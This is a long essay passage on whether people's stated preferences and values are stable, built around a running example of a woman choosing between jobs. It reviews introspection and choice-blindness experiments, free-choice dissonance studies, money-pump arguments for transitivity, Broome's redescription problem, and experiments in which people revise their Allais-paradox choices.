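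Wilson and Schooler propose that people often cannot say why they like something, so they mention whatever comes to mind easily and sounds sensible, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit. The MIT Press Reader gives grounds for caution about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have relied on poor memories of the taste. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to show much. The students may also have matched their ratings to their reasons to look consistent. Even without these problems, someone who disagrees with experts about jam need not be wrong about which jam she likes.

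In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted this last point, so they tested whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 female students a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters, such as one of a cat perched on a rope. Of these students, 22 wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other 21, the control group, wrote about their studies and career plans. They all then rated the posters and chose one to take home while the experimenter was out of the room. Eight of the students who had given reasons took a humorous poster, compared with only one in the control group.

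About 25 days later, the researchers reached 40 of the students by telephone. They asked whether each student still had her poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and what she would sell it for. On average, those who had given reasons scored about half a standard deviation lower on these measures.

Wilson and colleagues think that the appeal of a Monet is hard to put into words, while the good points of a funny poster are easy to name. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings followed their reasons very closely. The researchers suggest that the reasons faded from memory once the posters were at home, and that the students then went back to their usual way of judging pictures. They also checked whether giving reasons had made students like their chosen posters less on the day, or distinguish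 less sharply between the five posters, and found that it had done neither.

If this account is right, giving reasons changed some students' preferences but not their values. Both before and after giving reasons, they wanted a poster they would enjoy looking at, but they briefly misjudged which one that was. Ana could make the same mistake, because a salary is easier to cite as a reason than the pleasure of a free Sunday.

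The evidence for this account is thin, however. The researchers did not ask the students about the posters beforehand, and relied on the control group to show what the others would have thought. Because they assigned students to the groups at random, this is a reasonable way to estimate the group average, but it cannot show that any particular student changed her mind and then changed it back. On this account, the regret should also be concentrated among students who gave reasons and took a humorous poster. These students were the least satisfied, but the researchers reached only six of them, and those who gave reasons and took an art poster were also slightly less satisfied than average.

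Analysing reasons can disrupt people's attitudes, but Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which concentrating on feelings without trying to explain them did not disrupt attitudes in the same way. Giving reasons seemed to have less effect on students who had taken more art courses, perhaps because their beliefs about art were more consistent. Repeating the analysis may not reduce its effect, since in another study people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

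Posters may be a special case too. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* points out that a poster has no use beyond being pleasant to look at, so an immediate reaction is a good basis for choosing one. Ana's immediate reaction to a job offer is probably a worse guide to how she will feel about the job.

Direct replications of the jam and poster studies are hard to find, and related experiments have mixed results. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, gave 153 students 15 pieces of information about each of four flats. One group then spent four minutes listing reasons for liking and disliking the flats. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of students who thought silently, did an unrelated task or answered at once. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too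 much or too little?*, re-examined the study of college courses with a modified procedure. According to Thorsteinson and Withrow, students in that experiment who introspected remembered less of the important information. Poorer memory might have led them to choose worse courses without changing what they wanted from a course.

People with firm opinions may also be harder to shift. Crawford (2021) describes an experiment by Fernbach and colleagues in which giving reasons for a political position did not make people's positions less extreme.

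### Explaining a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will readily give reasons for a choice they did not make. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes their experiment, in which participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and picked the face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes showed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it, but on some of these occasions he had secretly swapped it for the other one. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and otherwise explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

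They later used a similar trick on supermarket shoppers, as *Magic at the marketplace* (2010) reports. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled it again while explaining their choice. The jars were divided in the middle, and the researchers turned them over so that the second sample came from the rejected option. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. According to *The Psychologist*, they were just as confident about their choice whether or not the researchers had switched the sample.

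A fluent and confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that the speaker ever had the preference she is explaining. If Ana's friend wrongly told her she had said that family comes first, she might go on to explain why it does. But the shoppers may well have preferred one jam when they first tasted the two. They were wrong about which jam they had picked, and they could make that mistake without liking either jam more or less than before. People often had no strong preference between the options, and *The right face at the wrong place* notes that the strength of a preference affects whether people detect a swap.

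Moral opinions are closer to values than a taste in jam is. In 2012, Hall and colleagues gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse some of the statements after people had answered. When participants discussed their answers, they failed to notice most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

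Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) then tested whether arguing like this has lasting effects. They asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly altered some of the answers to show the opposite position. They asked one group only to confirm the altered answers, and another to give arguments for them as well. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. They rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Opinions in both groups had moved towards the altered answers, but considerably further among those who had given arguments. The researchers found the same in a second experiment with 232 people.

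This is better evidence than the poster study that giving reasons can alter an attitude, because Strandberg and his colleagues knew what people had said beforehand, compared those who gave reasons with those who did not, and checked again a week later. But a week is short, and the participants started with a false belief about their own opinions. Someone who thinks she supported a tax earlier may reasonably assume she had good grounds, and may drop her support if she learns she was tricked. She could also change her mind about what the tax would achieve and still want the same things from a government.

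### Whether choosing makes people like something more

People may also come to like something because they chose it. In an experimental design that dates to Jack Brehm in 1956, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about the same, and then rate everything again. On average, they rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists usually explain this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they think. Someone who has turned down an attractive poster can reduce this discomfort by deciding that it was not so attractive.

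Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that Brehm's design would show this shift even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people each rate posters P and Q at 7 out of 10. Half of them have true ratings of 8 for P and 6 for Q, and half the reverse, but haste or mood led them all to write 7 for both. 80 per cent then choose the poster they really like better. When everyone rates the posters again, their errors cancel out on average, so the chosen posters average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 and the rejected ones 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. The chosen posters have gained 0.6 points and the rejected ones have lost 0.6, not because anyone's preferences changed but because the choices revealed differences that the first ratings had missed.

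Researchers had often included a control group that rated the items twice without choosing. Chen and Risen explain why this did not help. In a typical experiment, people chose between the items they had ranked seventh and ninth out of fifteen, and about a quarter picked the one they had ranked ninth. Experimenters often dropped these people from the comparison, but they could not drop the corresponding people from the control group because they didn't know what anyone in that group would have chosen. The remaining choosers were therefore more likely than the control group to have preferred the seventh-ranked item all along.

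Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the free-choice experiment with imaginary participants whose preferences could not change. The ratings of chosen items still rose relative to those of rejected ones. This happened after difficult choices but hardly at all after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. Easy choices had little effect because, when someone has already rated one item far above another, her choice between them adds little information.

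Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although part of the result can be recovered. The practical objection still holds because it also rests on an experiment. Chen and Risen had some participants rate everything twice before choosing, and their ratings spread apart too, which the choice could not have caused.

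People who choose last also make a good control group. In the example above, this group would show the same gap of 1.2 points. If people who chose after the first rating but before the second showed a gap of 1.5, at most 0.3 of it would be due to choosing. Chen and Risen found no extra gap in their first experiment. When they made the choice more important to participants, they found an extra gap that narrowly missed statistical significance.

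Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem differently. They told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up for two thousandths of a second, and asked them to choose one. In fact, only meaningless strings of letters appeared, so the choices could not reflect what anyone preferred. Participants still grew fonder of the destinations they thought they had picked, but not when a computer made the choice.

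Izuma and Murayama combined four studies with suitable controls and estimated the effect of choosing at 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 in an earlier review of 18 studies. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* reports a later replication of one of the four, in which ratings of the chosen and rejected options again spread further apart when people chose after the first rating and before the second than when they chose after both. Johansson et al. (2013) used choice blindness to reply to Chen and Risen, and also concluded that choices can affect later preferences. In choice blindness, some people come to believe they chose a face they had rejected. This helps because a later shift towards that face goes against the preference that their real choice revealed.

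Choosing probably shifts people's ratings a little, but the reason is less certain. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses a failed attempt by many laboratories to reproduce another standard dissonance experiment. That experiment tests what happens when people agree to argue against their own views, so the failure does not directly count against the effect of choosing.

*The right face at the wrong place* lists other possible causes of preference change after false feedback, including memory and a wish to be consistent. If Ana repeats that she prefers the better-paid job only because she thinks she chose it before and wants to be consistent, what she says has changed, but she may still care about the same things.

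### What a better test would look like

Chen and Risen's objection mostly does not apply to the job-offer experiments by Dan Simon and colleagues, in which students' ratings shifted to support the job they were about to choose. In Brehm's design, researchers pick items with similar first ratings, so any difference those ratings missed tends to appear in the second ratings as a false shift. Simon's students all rated the same features regardless of their first ratings, so chance errors should not push the later ratings in any particular direction. In the first experiment, the researchers also influenced the choice through what they said about the firms' locations. They did not do this in the second, so a passing mood could have affected both the later ratings and the choice.

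Simon's results cast doubt on some evidence that how people think makes little difference to what they choose. The MIT Press Reader describes studies in which people chose between cars after thinking carefully, after a distraction or immediately. In all three conditions, most people picked the car that did best according to their own ratings of how important each feature was. This is good evidence of stable preferences only if researchers collected the ratings before people chose, because ratings given afterward may have shifted to fit the choice.

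Most of these experiments concerned posters, jams, imaginary jobs or answers on a scale, and the participants had little at stake. The results give Ana good reason to distrust what she says just after explaining herself, but they do not show that an hour of questions could change something she has cared about for years.

Researchers could test whether thinking about one's reasons alters what one wants by recruiting people who are actually choosing between jobs. They could ask each person several times over a month how much of her salary she would give up to keep her weekends free. They would then randomly assign half the group to spend an hour discussing their reasons and the other half to spend it on something unrelated. Everyone would answer again the next day and three months later. The early answers would show where each person started and how much her answers normally varied, and the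 control group would show how much answers drift without the discussion. The answers after three months would show whether any shift lasted.

The researchers should compare everyone who had the conversation with everyone who did not, regardless of the job they took. They should also look at how far each person's preferences moved, because the average might stay the same if half moved towards money and half towards family. And they should ask what people believe about the jobs, since a new belief could also change an answer.

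If Ana's answers were all close to 5 per cent of her salary before the hour and close to 15 per cent three months later, while her beliefs about the jobs stayed the same, the strength of one of her values probably changed. If her earlier answers ranged from 2 to 20 per cent and then settled at 15, she more likely formed a value. It is harder to show that the hour revealed a value she already had, because someone who had not noticed how much she cared about her weekends would also give different answers before and after. The researchers would also need a record of what she did in previous years, such as turning down overtime, and would have to check whether her later answers fit it better than her earlier ones.

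## Whether the demand for consistency is neutral about what one cares about

Ana's explanations of her choices may be unreliable, so her friend might look for contradictions among the choices instead. This would also seem fairer to her. If she prefers job A to job B, job B to job C, and job C to job A, he can point out the cycle without having any opinion about money or weekends. Transitivity rules out the cycle but allows all six ways of ranking the three jobs from best to worst.

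### Paying to end up where one started

The usual argument for transitivity is that other people can exploit anyone who violates it, leaving her worse off by her own standards. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a professor in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor would give up $500 to go up one rank, but not $1,000 to go up two. So he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange.

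| Exchange | Why the professor accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C pays $1,000 more | $20 |
| C for B | B is a rank higher for $500 less | $40 |
| B for A | A is a rank higher for $500 less | $60 |

The professor now has the contract he began with and $60 less, and the dean can offer him C again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The dean doesn't need to think that rank matters more than salary, or the reverse. He doesn't need to take money either, because the argument requires only that the professor end up worse off in some respect the professor cares about. For example, an exploiter could take hours of prayer from a monk with cyclic preferences.

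The professor can protect himself if he knows in advance which offers are coming. He can see that once he had B, he would pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave him with A and $60 less. He would rather have C, so he buys C for $20 and stops there.

But Gustafsson describes another set of offers that works against someone who thinks ahead. Suppose the dean first asks the professor for $20 to keep A with no further offers. If he refuses, the dean will offer to exchange A for B at no charge, and if he refuses that too, to exchange A for C. The professor knows he would accept C at the end. Refusing B would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B, so he would accept B. Refusing to pay would then leave him with B, and he prefers A even with $20 less. So he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by turning down all three offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler,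 More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, favour arrangements in which the recommended move always ends the trading, so that the professor doesn't have to trust himself to choose well after choosing irrationally.

Few people will ever meet such a dean. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) cites a review of more than 100 studies that found no evidence of anyone exploiting inconsistent people in this way. He also points out that someone who takes the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best can have cyclic preferences and never trade in circles. Gustafsson answers that whether a person is rational should not depend on the situations she happens to face. That is a fair answer if the argument is about what rationality requires, but it gives Ana no reason to expect that she will ever lose anything because of a cycle among her preferences.

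### When one outcome is really two

The argument also assumes that the professor ends up with the same thing he had at the start. That is easy to accept for a contract, but less easy in a case that the economist Amartya Sen described. As Mamou tells it, a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered both apples, he takes the small one, because leaving the small one for his host would be rude. His preferences therefore seem to form a cycle.

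Hardly anyone would call the guest irrational. He ranks taking the big apple politely above the orange, the orange above the small apple, and the small apple above taking the big apple rudely. His preferences do not form a cycle once the outcomes include manners as well as fruit.

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, used a similar example to argue that consistency cannot be neutral between values. Maurice prefers staying at home (H) to visiting Rome (R), because visiting cities bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering (M), because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, since that seems cultured. If ">" means "preferred to", his preferences are:

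H > R > M > H

Maurice can reply that he was never talking about just three outcomes. Let Hr be staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and Hm staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. Only Hm is cowardly. His preferences are then:

Hr > R > M > Hm

His preferences no longer form a cycle. Transitivity now requires him to prefer Hr to mountaineering, Rome to Hm, and Hr to Hm, and nothing he has said conflicts with any of these.

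But the same method removes every cycle. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If we divide X into "X when the alternative is Y" and "X when the alternative is Z", we can rank the first above Y and the second below Z, and the preferences are transitive. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he dislikes some shares when he sees them next to certain others. If Fiat beside Renault is one outcome and Fiat beside Volkswagen another, his preferences are as transitive as Maurice's. Redescribing outcomes would also remove violations of other consistency requirements, including the one that many people violate in the Allais choices between gambles. If people may always redescribe outcomes like this, no pattern of choices can be inconsistent.

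Broome considered two rules to prevent this. Under the first, outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between two of them unless something about them makes a preference rational. Both rules exclude certain preferences regardless of whether they fit with the person's other preferences. A moderate Humean cannot accept this, because she cannot deny anyone what Broome calls "the right to prefer anything to anything else" so long as the preference is consistent with their others. He concluded that she must either accept every pattern of choices or stop being a Humean.

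Broome thought a difference between outcomes counts if it makes one better or worse than another. Maurice may therefore treat Hr and Hm differently if staying at home really would be cowardly, but only because cowardice really is bad. Filipović shows how hard this standard is to apply by changing the story. In the new version, Maurice doesn't mind being a coward, but if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether feeling silly makes the evening worse in the relevant way depends on whether it is reasonable for him to mind. Deciding that requires a judgment about what is worth caring about, which transitivity does not provide.

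### Whether the threat of exploitation settles the matter

The money pump might show which descriptions are acceptable, since a description is of little use to Maurice if he can still lose money after adopting it. Suppose he has a place on a mountaineering trip. He pays $20 to go to Rome instead and another $20 to stay at home. The exploiter then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third $20 to go. He has lost $60 and is back on the mountaineering trip, even though his redescribed preferences are transitive.

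Broome dismissed this as sharp practice, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. The exploiter's offer turned an innocent evening at home into a cowardly one, and Maurice then paid to get out of it. Filipović objects that the exploiter used no knowledge that Maurice lacked. He argues that if people with transitive preferences can still be exploited this way, avoiding such exploitation is not a reason to have transitive preferences.

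In the dean's other set of offers, Maurice is at home, and someone will leave him alone for $20. If he doesn't pay, she will offer him Rome, and if he refuses Rome, the mountains. Reasoning as the professor did, he pays. He could have stayed at home for nothing only by refusing the mountains, which would have made the evening Hm, the outcome he likes least. If he doesn't also think it cowardly to pay not to be asked, he has bought something he wanted for $20. Whether he has lost by his own standards depends on whether staying at home after paying is the same outcome as staying at home after refusing the mountains, so one cannot use his apparent loss to prove that they are the same.

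Gustafsson, who thinks money pumps show that cyclic preferences are irrational, accepts that the argument needs a rule for when two outcomes count as the same. His rule is that they do exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. In a case like Maurice's, he finds it plausible that a person may rationally care about being a coward but not about which alternative was on offer. He also needs the rule for the professor, who could otherwise say that he strongly dislikes paying for a contract he could have kept for nothing, and so would rather have B. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this over and above the $20. Yet plenty of people mind being taken for a fool more than they mind losing $20. The rule may be a good one, but it restricts what people may care about, so it supports Broome.

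### Asking whether the person really cares

In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier, who is sympathetic to the Humean view, tries to save moderate Humeanism without telling Maurice what to care about. He proposes asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home *because* of what it would mean to refuse the mountains. On this proposal, Maurice's preferences are irrational if he never noticed the cycle, or if he noticed it but didn't care about this difference.

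Dreier makes this into a test by asking Maurice to compare Hr with mountaineering. Maurice can never face that choice, because Hr is staying at home when the alternative is Rome. But he can imagine staying at home without being a coward, and consider whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. His redescribed ranking implies that he would. If he still prefers mountaineering, cowardice does not explain his choices, and they are inconsistent after all.

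Mamou gives two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more than skiing. But if she went to Rome when she could have stayed at home, the historical rivalry between Italy and her country would make her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but nothing suggests that she prefers Hr to the mountains, so she can fail the test. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she also prefers Hr to the mountains because she so enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome. She passes, but Mamou doesn't think this preference justifies her choices, because her feelings about Rome when she could have stayed at home explain them.

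Mauricette's case shows that the test should not always be about staying at home. She distinguishes going to Rome when the alternative is mountaineering (Rm) from going there when the alternative is home (Rh), and her ranking is Rm > M > H > Rh. She should therefore consider whether she prefers Rm to home, and presumably she does. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and objects that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational. But they would need to check only the ones that follow from their own explanations. Alanis is not much of a problem for Dreier, because showing that the test is too easy requires an irrational person who passes it, and she isn't irrational.

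Filipović thinks Herb is such a person. Herb could sincerely prefer a Fiat share offered alongside a Renault share to a Volkswagen share, and so meet the demand for consistency, while his choices still form a cycle. However, Herb's only aim is a high return, and the return on a Fiat share doesn't depend on which other shares he was offered. A Humean can therefore criticise him for choosing badly by his own standards without forbidding anyone to care about which shares are offered together. If Herb does care about this for its own sake, a high return is not his only aim, and a Humean should accept him as an eccentric.

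This seems to be the best reply to Broome. It doesn't rule out any value, and it still leaves some people inconsistent. The Las Vegas gamblers who chose a safe bet and then asked more for the long shot would probably not say that naming a price had made the long shot a better bet. The drawback, as Broome pointed out, is that the reply allows any pattern of preferences between options a person could actually choose between, provided she cares about the right differences. So nobody can tell from her choices alone whether she is inconsistent.

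### Properties and relevant descriptions

As Mamou explains, Philip Pettit thought that people want options because of the properties those options have. For example, John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. He wants to go because of one property of the evening out and does not want to go because of another. Pettit concluded that decision theory needs an account of when outcomes are the same, based on such properties and on the ordinary ways people explain one another's behaviour.

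This fits Maurice and the fruit eater well, since cowardice and rudeness are familiar reasons for avoiding something. But "next to a Volkswagen share" is a property too, and someone still has to decide whether it counts. One could exclude properties that consist only in which alternatives were available, but Filipović shows that Herb could get round this by citing something else about Fiat, such as Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War, which he considers only when the alternative is a German share. Relying on ordinary explanations would exclude Herb's reasons, but on the wrong grounds. People readily understand a fear of looking cowardly because many of them share it, so this approach favours common values over strange ones. Mamou also objects that Pettit never properly supported his claim that decision theory must depend on ordinary psychology.

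Mamou argues that Broome expected decision theory to do something outside its scope. Anyone who applies the theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything the person cares about. In a textbook example about bets on the colour of a ball, the assumption is that the gambler cares only about the money, not about how pretty the ball is. Maurice could describe his options as R, M and H, or as R, M, Hr and Hm, but he can't claim that both descriptions capture exactly what matters to him. He is inconsistent if the shorter one does, but not if the longer one does. Mamou thinks a separate theory should settle which description is right, and that moderate Humeans, who make a claim only about decision theory, need not take a side.

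The same assumption lies behind one of the best-known examples of inconsistency. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble, although the numbers were the same. Mamou points out that these choices are inconsistent only if the people who made them regard being saved and not dying as the same thing.

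This is a good account of what decision theorists assume, but it moves Broome's problem into the separate theory without solving it. If that theory allows whatever matters to the agent, Herb's longer description is as good as Maurice's. If it doesn't, someone has to decide which of the agent's concerns to ignore. Mamou allows that an argument against the Humean view might still succeed at that stage. Filipović concludes that looking for acceptable redescriptions is a mistake, and would keep Maurice's original three options and deny that transitivity applies in every situation. Maurice's cyclic preferences would then be rational, but finding a cycle would not be enough to show that anyone had made a mistake.

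### Using a contradiction to find out what someone values

Suppose Ana gets a third offer, job C, in her father's firm. She prefers job A, which pays better, to job B, which leaves her weekends free. She also prefers B to C, but she prefers C to A. Her friend would do better to ask her what is different about taking A when C is the alternative than to tell her to drop one of these preferences.

Perhaps she thinks it would be disloyal to turn her father down for more money, but not for time with her daughter. Taking A then means something different when the alternative is B than when it is C, so her preferences are consistent. Her friend has learned something about her that he might not have learned from any single choice. If he had insisted that the salary and hours of job A are the same either way, he would have been deciding for her that loyalty to her father should not count.

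He should not simply believe her explanation, because people readily make up reasons for their choices. He can apply Dreier's test by asking which job she would take if her father didn't mind. If loyalty explains the cycle, she should then prefer A to C. He can also check whether she has shown the same loyalty elsewhere, such as by turning down other well-paid work to help her father.

He also has to check that his questions are about the same outcomes. Mamou discusses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which a vaguely described outcome is worth the average of the more specific outcomes it covers, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maurice values Hr at 10, Rome at 7, mountaineering at 4 and Hm at 0. If someone asks how he feels about staying at home in general, and he thinks the alternative is equally likely to be Rome or the mountains, home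 is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so he ranks it below Rome and above the mountains. But given an actual choice between home and Rome, he will stay at home. Ana's general statements may conflict with her particular choices in the same way, without her having changed her mind or made a mistake.

Ana may also be unable to think of any difference that matters to her. She is then inconsistent by her own standards, but she cannot tell from the contradiction which preference to give up. Job A comes first if she reverses her preference for C over A, job B if she reverses A over B, and job C if she reverses B over C. She might recall years of turning down overtime and realise that she never really preferred A to B. But if she just reasons from preferring A to B and B to C to a new preference for A over C, she has learned nothing about what she wanted. Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in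 attitudes*, distinguish reasoning *about* one's attitudes, which is how people discover them, from reasoning *in* them, which is how they form new ones. Ana would be reasoning in her preferences, and if her friend chose the two she started from, he would also have chosen which job she ranked first.

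## Whether people shown an inconsistency correct a mistake or give up a preference

Ana cannot tell from a cycle among her preferences which one to give up. The statistician Leonard Savage thought he could tell in his own case. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke a rule he considered part of being rational. He later reconsidered the problem, reversed one of his answers, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

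### Savage's table

In a common version of the problem, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing
- C: an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D, as Savage did. In the *Twin-2K-500* (2025) survey of over 2,000 people, 69.2 per cent of those offered the first choice took A, and 57.2 per cent of those offered the second took D. Each person saw only one of the choices, but if the two groups were alike, at least 26.4 per cent (69.2 + 57.2 − 100) would have chosen both A and D.

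Savage imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Savage's *sure-thing principle* is that people should ignore any outcome that two options share, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. *Independence* is a closely related rule for gambles with known probabilities. Under this rule, someone who prefers one gamble to another should keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Choosing A over B and D over C breaks both rules.

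Expected utility theory gives the same result. If *u* stands for how much a sum is worth to someone, she prefers A to B only if

0.11 × *u*($1 million) > 0.10 × *u*($5 million) + 0.01 × *u*($0)

and she prefers C to D under exactly the same condition. However she values money, she cannot prefer both A and D and be maximising expected utility.

This alone would have allowed Savage to give up either choice. To decide between them, he asked himself what he would want if he knew the ticket's number was between 1 and 11. He would then be choosing between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million (his own sums were half as large). He preferred the certain money, so he kept A and switched from D to C.

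Perhaps Savage found out what he had wanted all along. Chances of 10 and 11 per cent look much the same, so a person can easily choose D for its bigger prize without noticing that it carries the same extra risk as B. On this reading, he cared only about how much money he would get and how likely he was to get it, and the table helped him see what that implied.

But the table may also have hidden something he cared about. A guarantees a million dollars, and comparing A with B one column at a time hides this. Allais thought it reasonable to give up some expected winnings for certainty when it is on offer, and to go for the larger prize when a win is unlikely anyway. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant his problem as an argument about "the rational man", not as a description of real people. Savage's extra question also brought certainty back in, because he compared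 a sure million with a risk, although neither C nor D offers anything for certain. Someone who likes certainty might prefer the million for that reason, and then wrongly apply the answer to C and D.

One could also say that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a sure million. This removes the inconsistency but raises Broome's problem of which redescriptions to allow. Savage admitted he still felt drawn to his original choices. He might feel this way because they reflected an illusion he had seen through or a preference he had talked himself out of.

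According to *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014), Savage and Allais never found common ground, because Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute and Savage did not. But researchers can at least test whether other people revise their choices as Savage did.

### Giving people the opposing argument

MacCrimmon (1968) reported one of the first attempts to test this in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*. He gave people choices in which they were likely to violate the standard rules of decision theory, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. They found transitivity compelling and wanted to correct their violations of it. But people who change their answers while talking to a decision theorist may only be deferring to him.

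In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who broke the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they all chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small, though, and the choices were imaginary.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) credit Humphrey and Kruse with confirming this finding by modern standards. In Humphrey and Kruse's 2024 experiment, 147 people made the choices for real money, and 60 of them broke the principle at first. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to breaking it after reading Allais's argument, so the number breaking it rose from 60 to 61. Sixteen people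 switched from Allais's pattern to obeying the principle, and 31 switched from obeying it to Allais's pattern.

An experimenter who used only Savage's argument would have seen more than half of the violators switch to obeying the principle, and might have concluded that most violations are mistakes. One who used only Allais's argument would have seen more than a third of the people who had obeyed the principle abandon it, and might have concluded that obeying it was the mistake. Some of the people who switched may have had no firm preference and formed one as they read, and others might have changed their answers without any argument. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), where people faced the same choices over five rounds, the share who violated independence fell from 32 to 25 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

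### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly students, to judge rules for choosing between gambles before they knew they had broken any. They showed each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles. People who selected a rule agreed to let it make a choice for them if the experimenters picked that decision for payment. About 85 per cent selected each of six standard rules. The participants then chose between actual gambles, and three-quarters of those who had selected the independence rule broke it at least once.

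Finally, the researchers showed each person the rules she had selected next to the choices that broke them. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts with standard rules, dropped the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the changed choices as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

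To see how many people were merely complying, the researchers had included the reverse of each rule. Reverse transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. Only about one person in ten selected each reversed rule. If people change their choices to fit a reversed rule as often as to fit the real one, the changes are poor evidence that they saw a mistake when shown the real rule. The researchers also ran an online version with 500 people, where independence was the only standard rule they tested in this way. The table below gives percentages of conflicts. In the remaining cases, people did something else, such as changing their choices but still breaking the rule. "Irrelevant alternatives" is the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed.

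| Rule | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Its reverse | 14 | 43 | 38 |
| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Its reverse | 0 | 50 | 23 |
| Independence | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Its reverse | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| Independence, online | 31 | 24 | 40 |
| Its reverse, online | 31 | 22 | 41 |

For transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, the difference is large enough to suggest that many people did see a mistake. But online, people were just as likely to change their choices to fit the reverse of independence, the rule that bears on Savage, as to fit independence itself. One reason may be that many of them understood neither version. People who did worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to select the reverse of independence.

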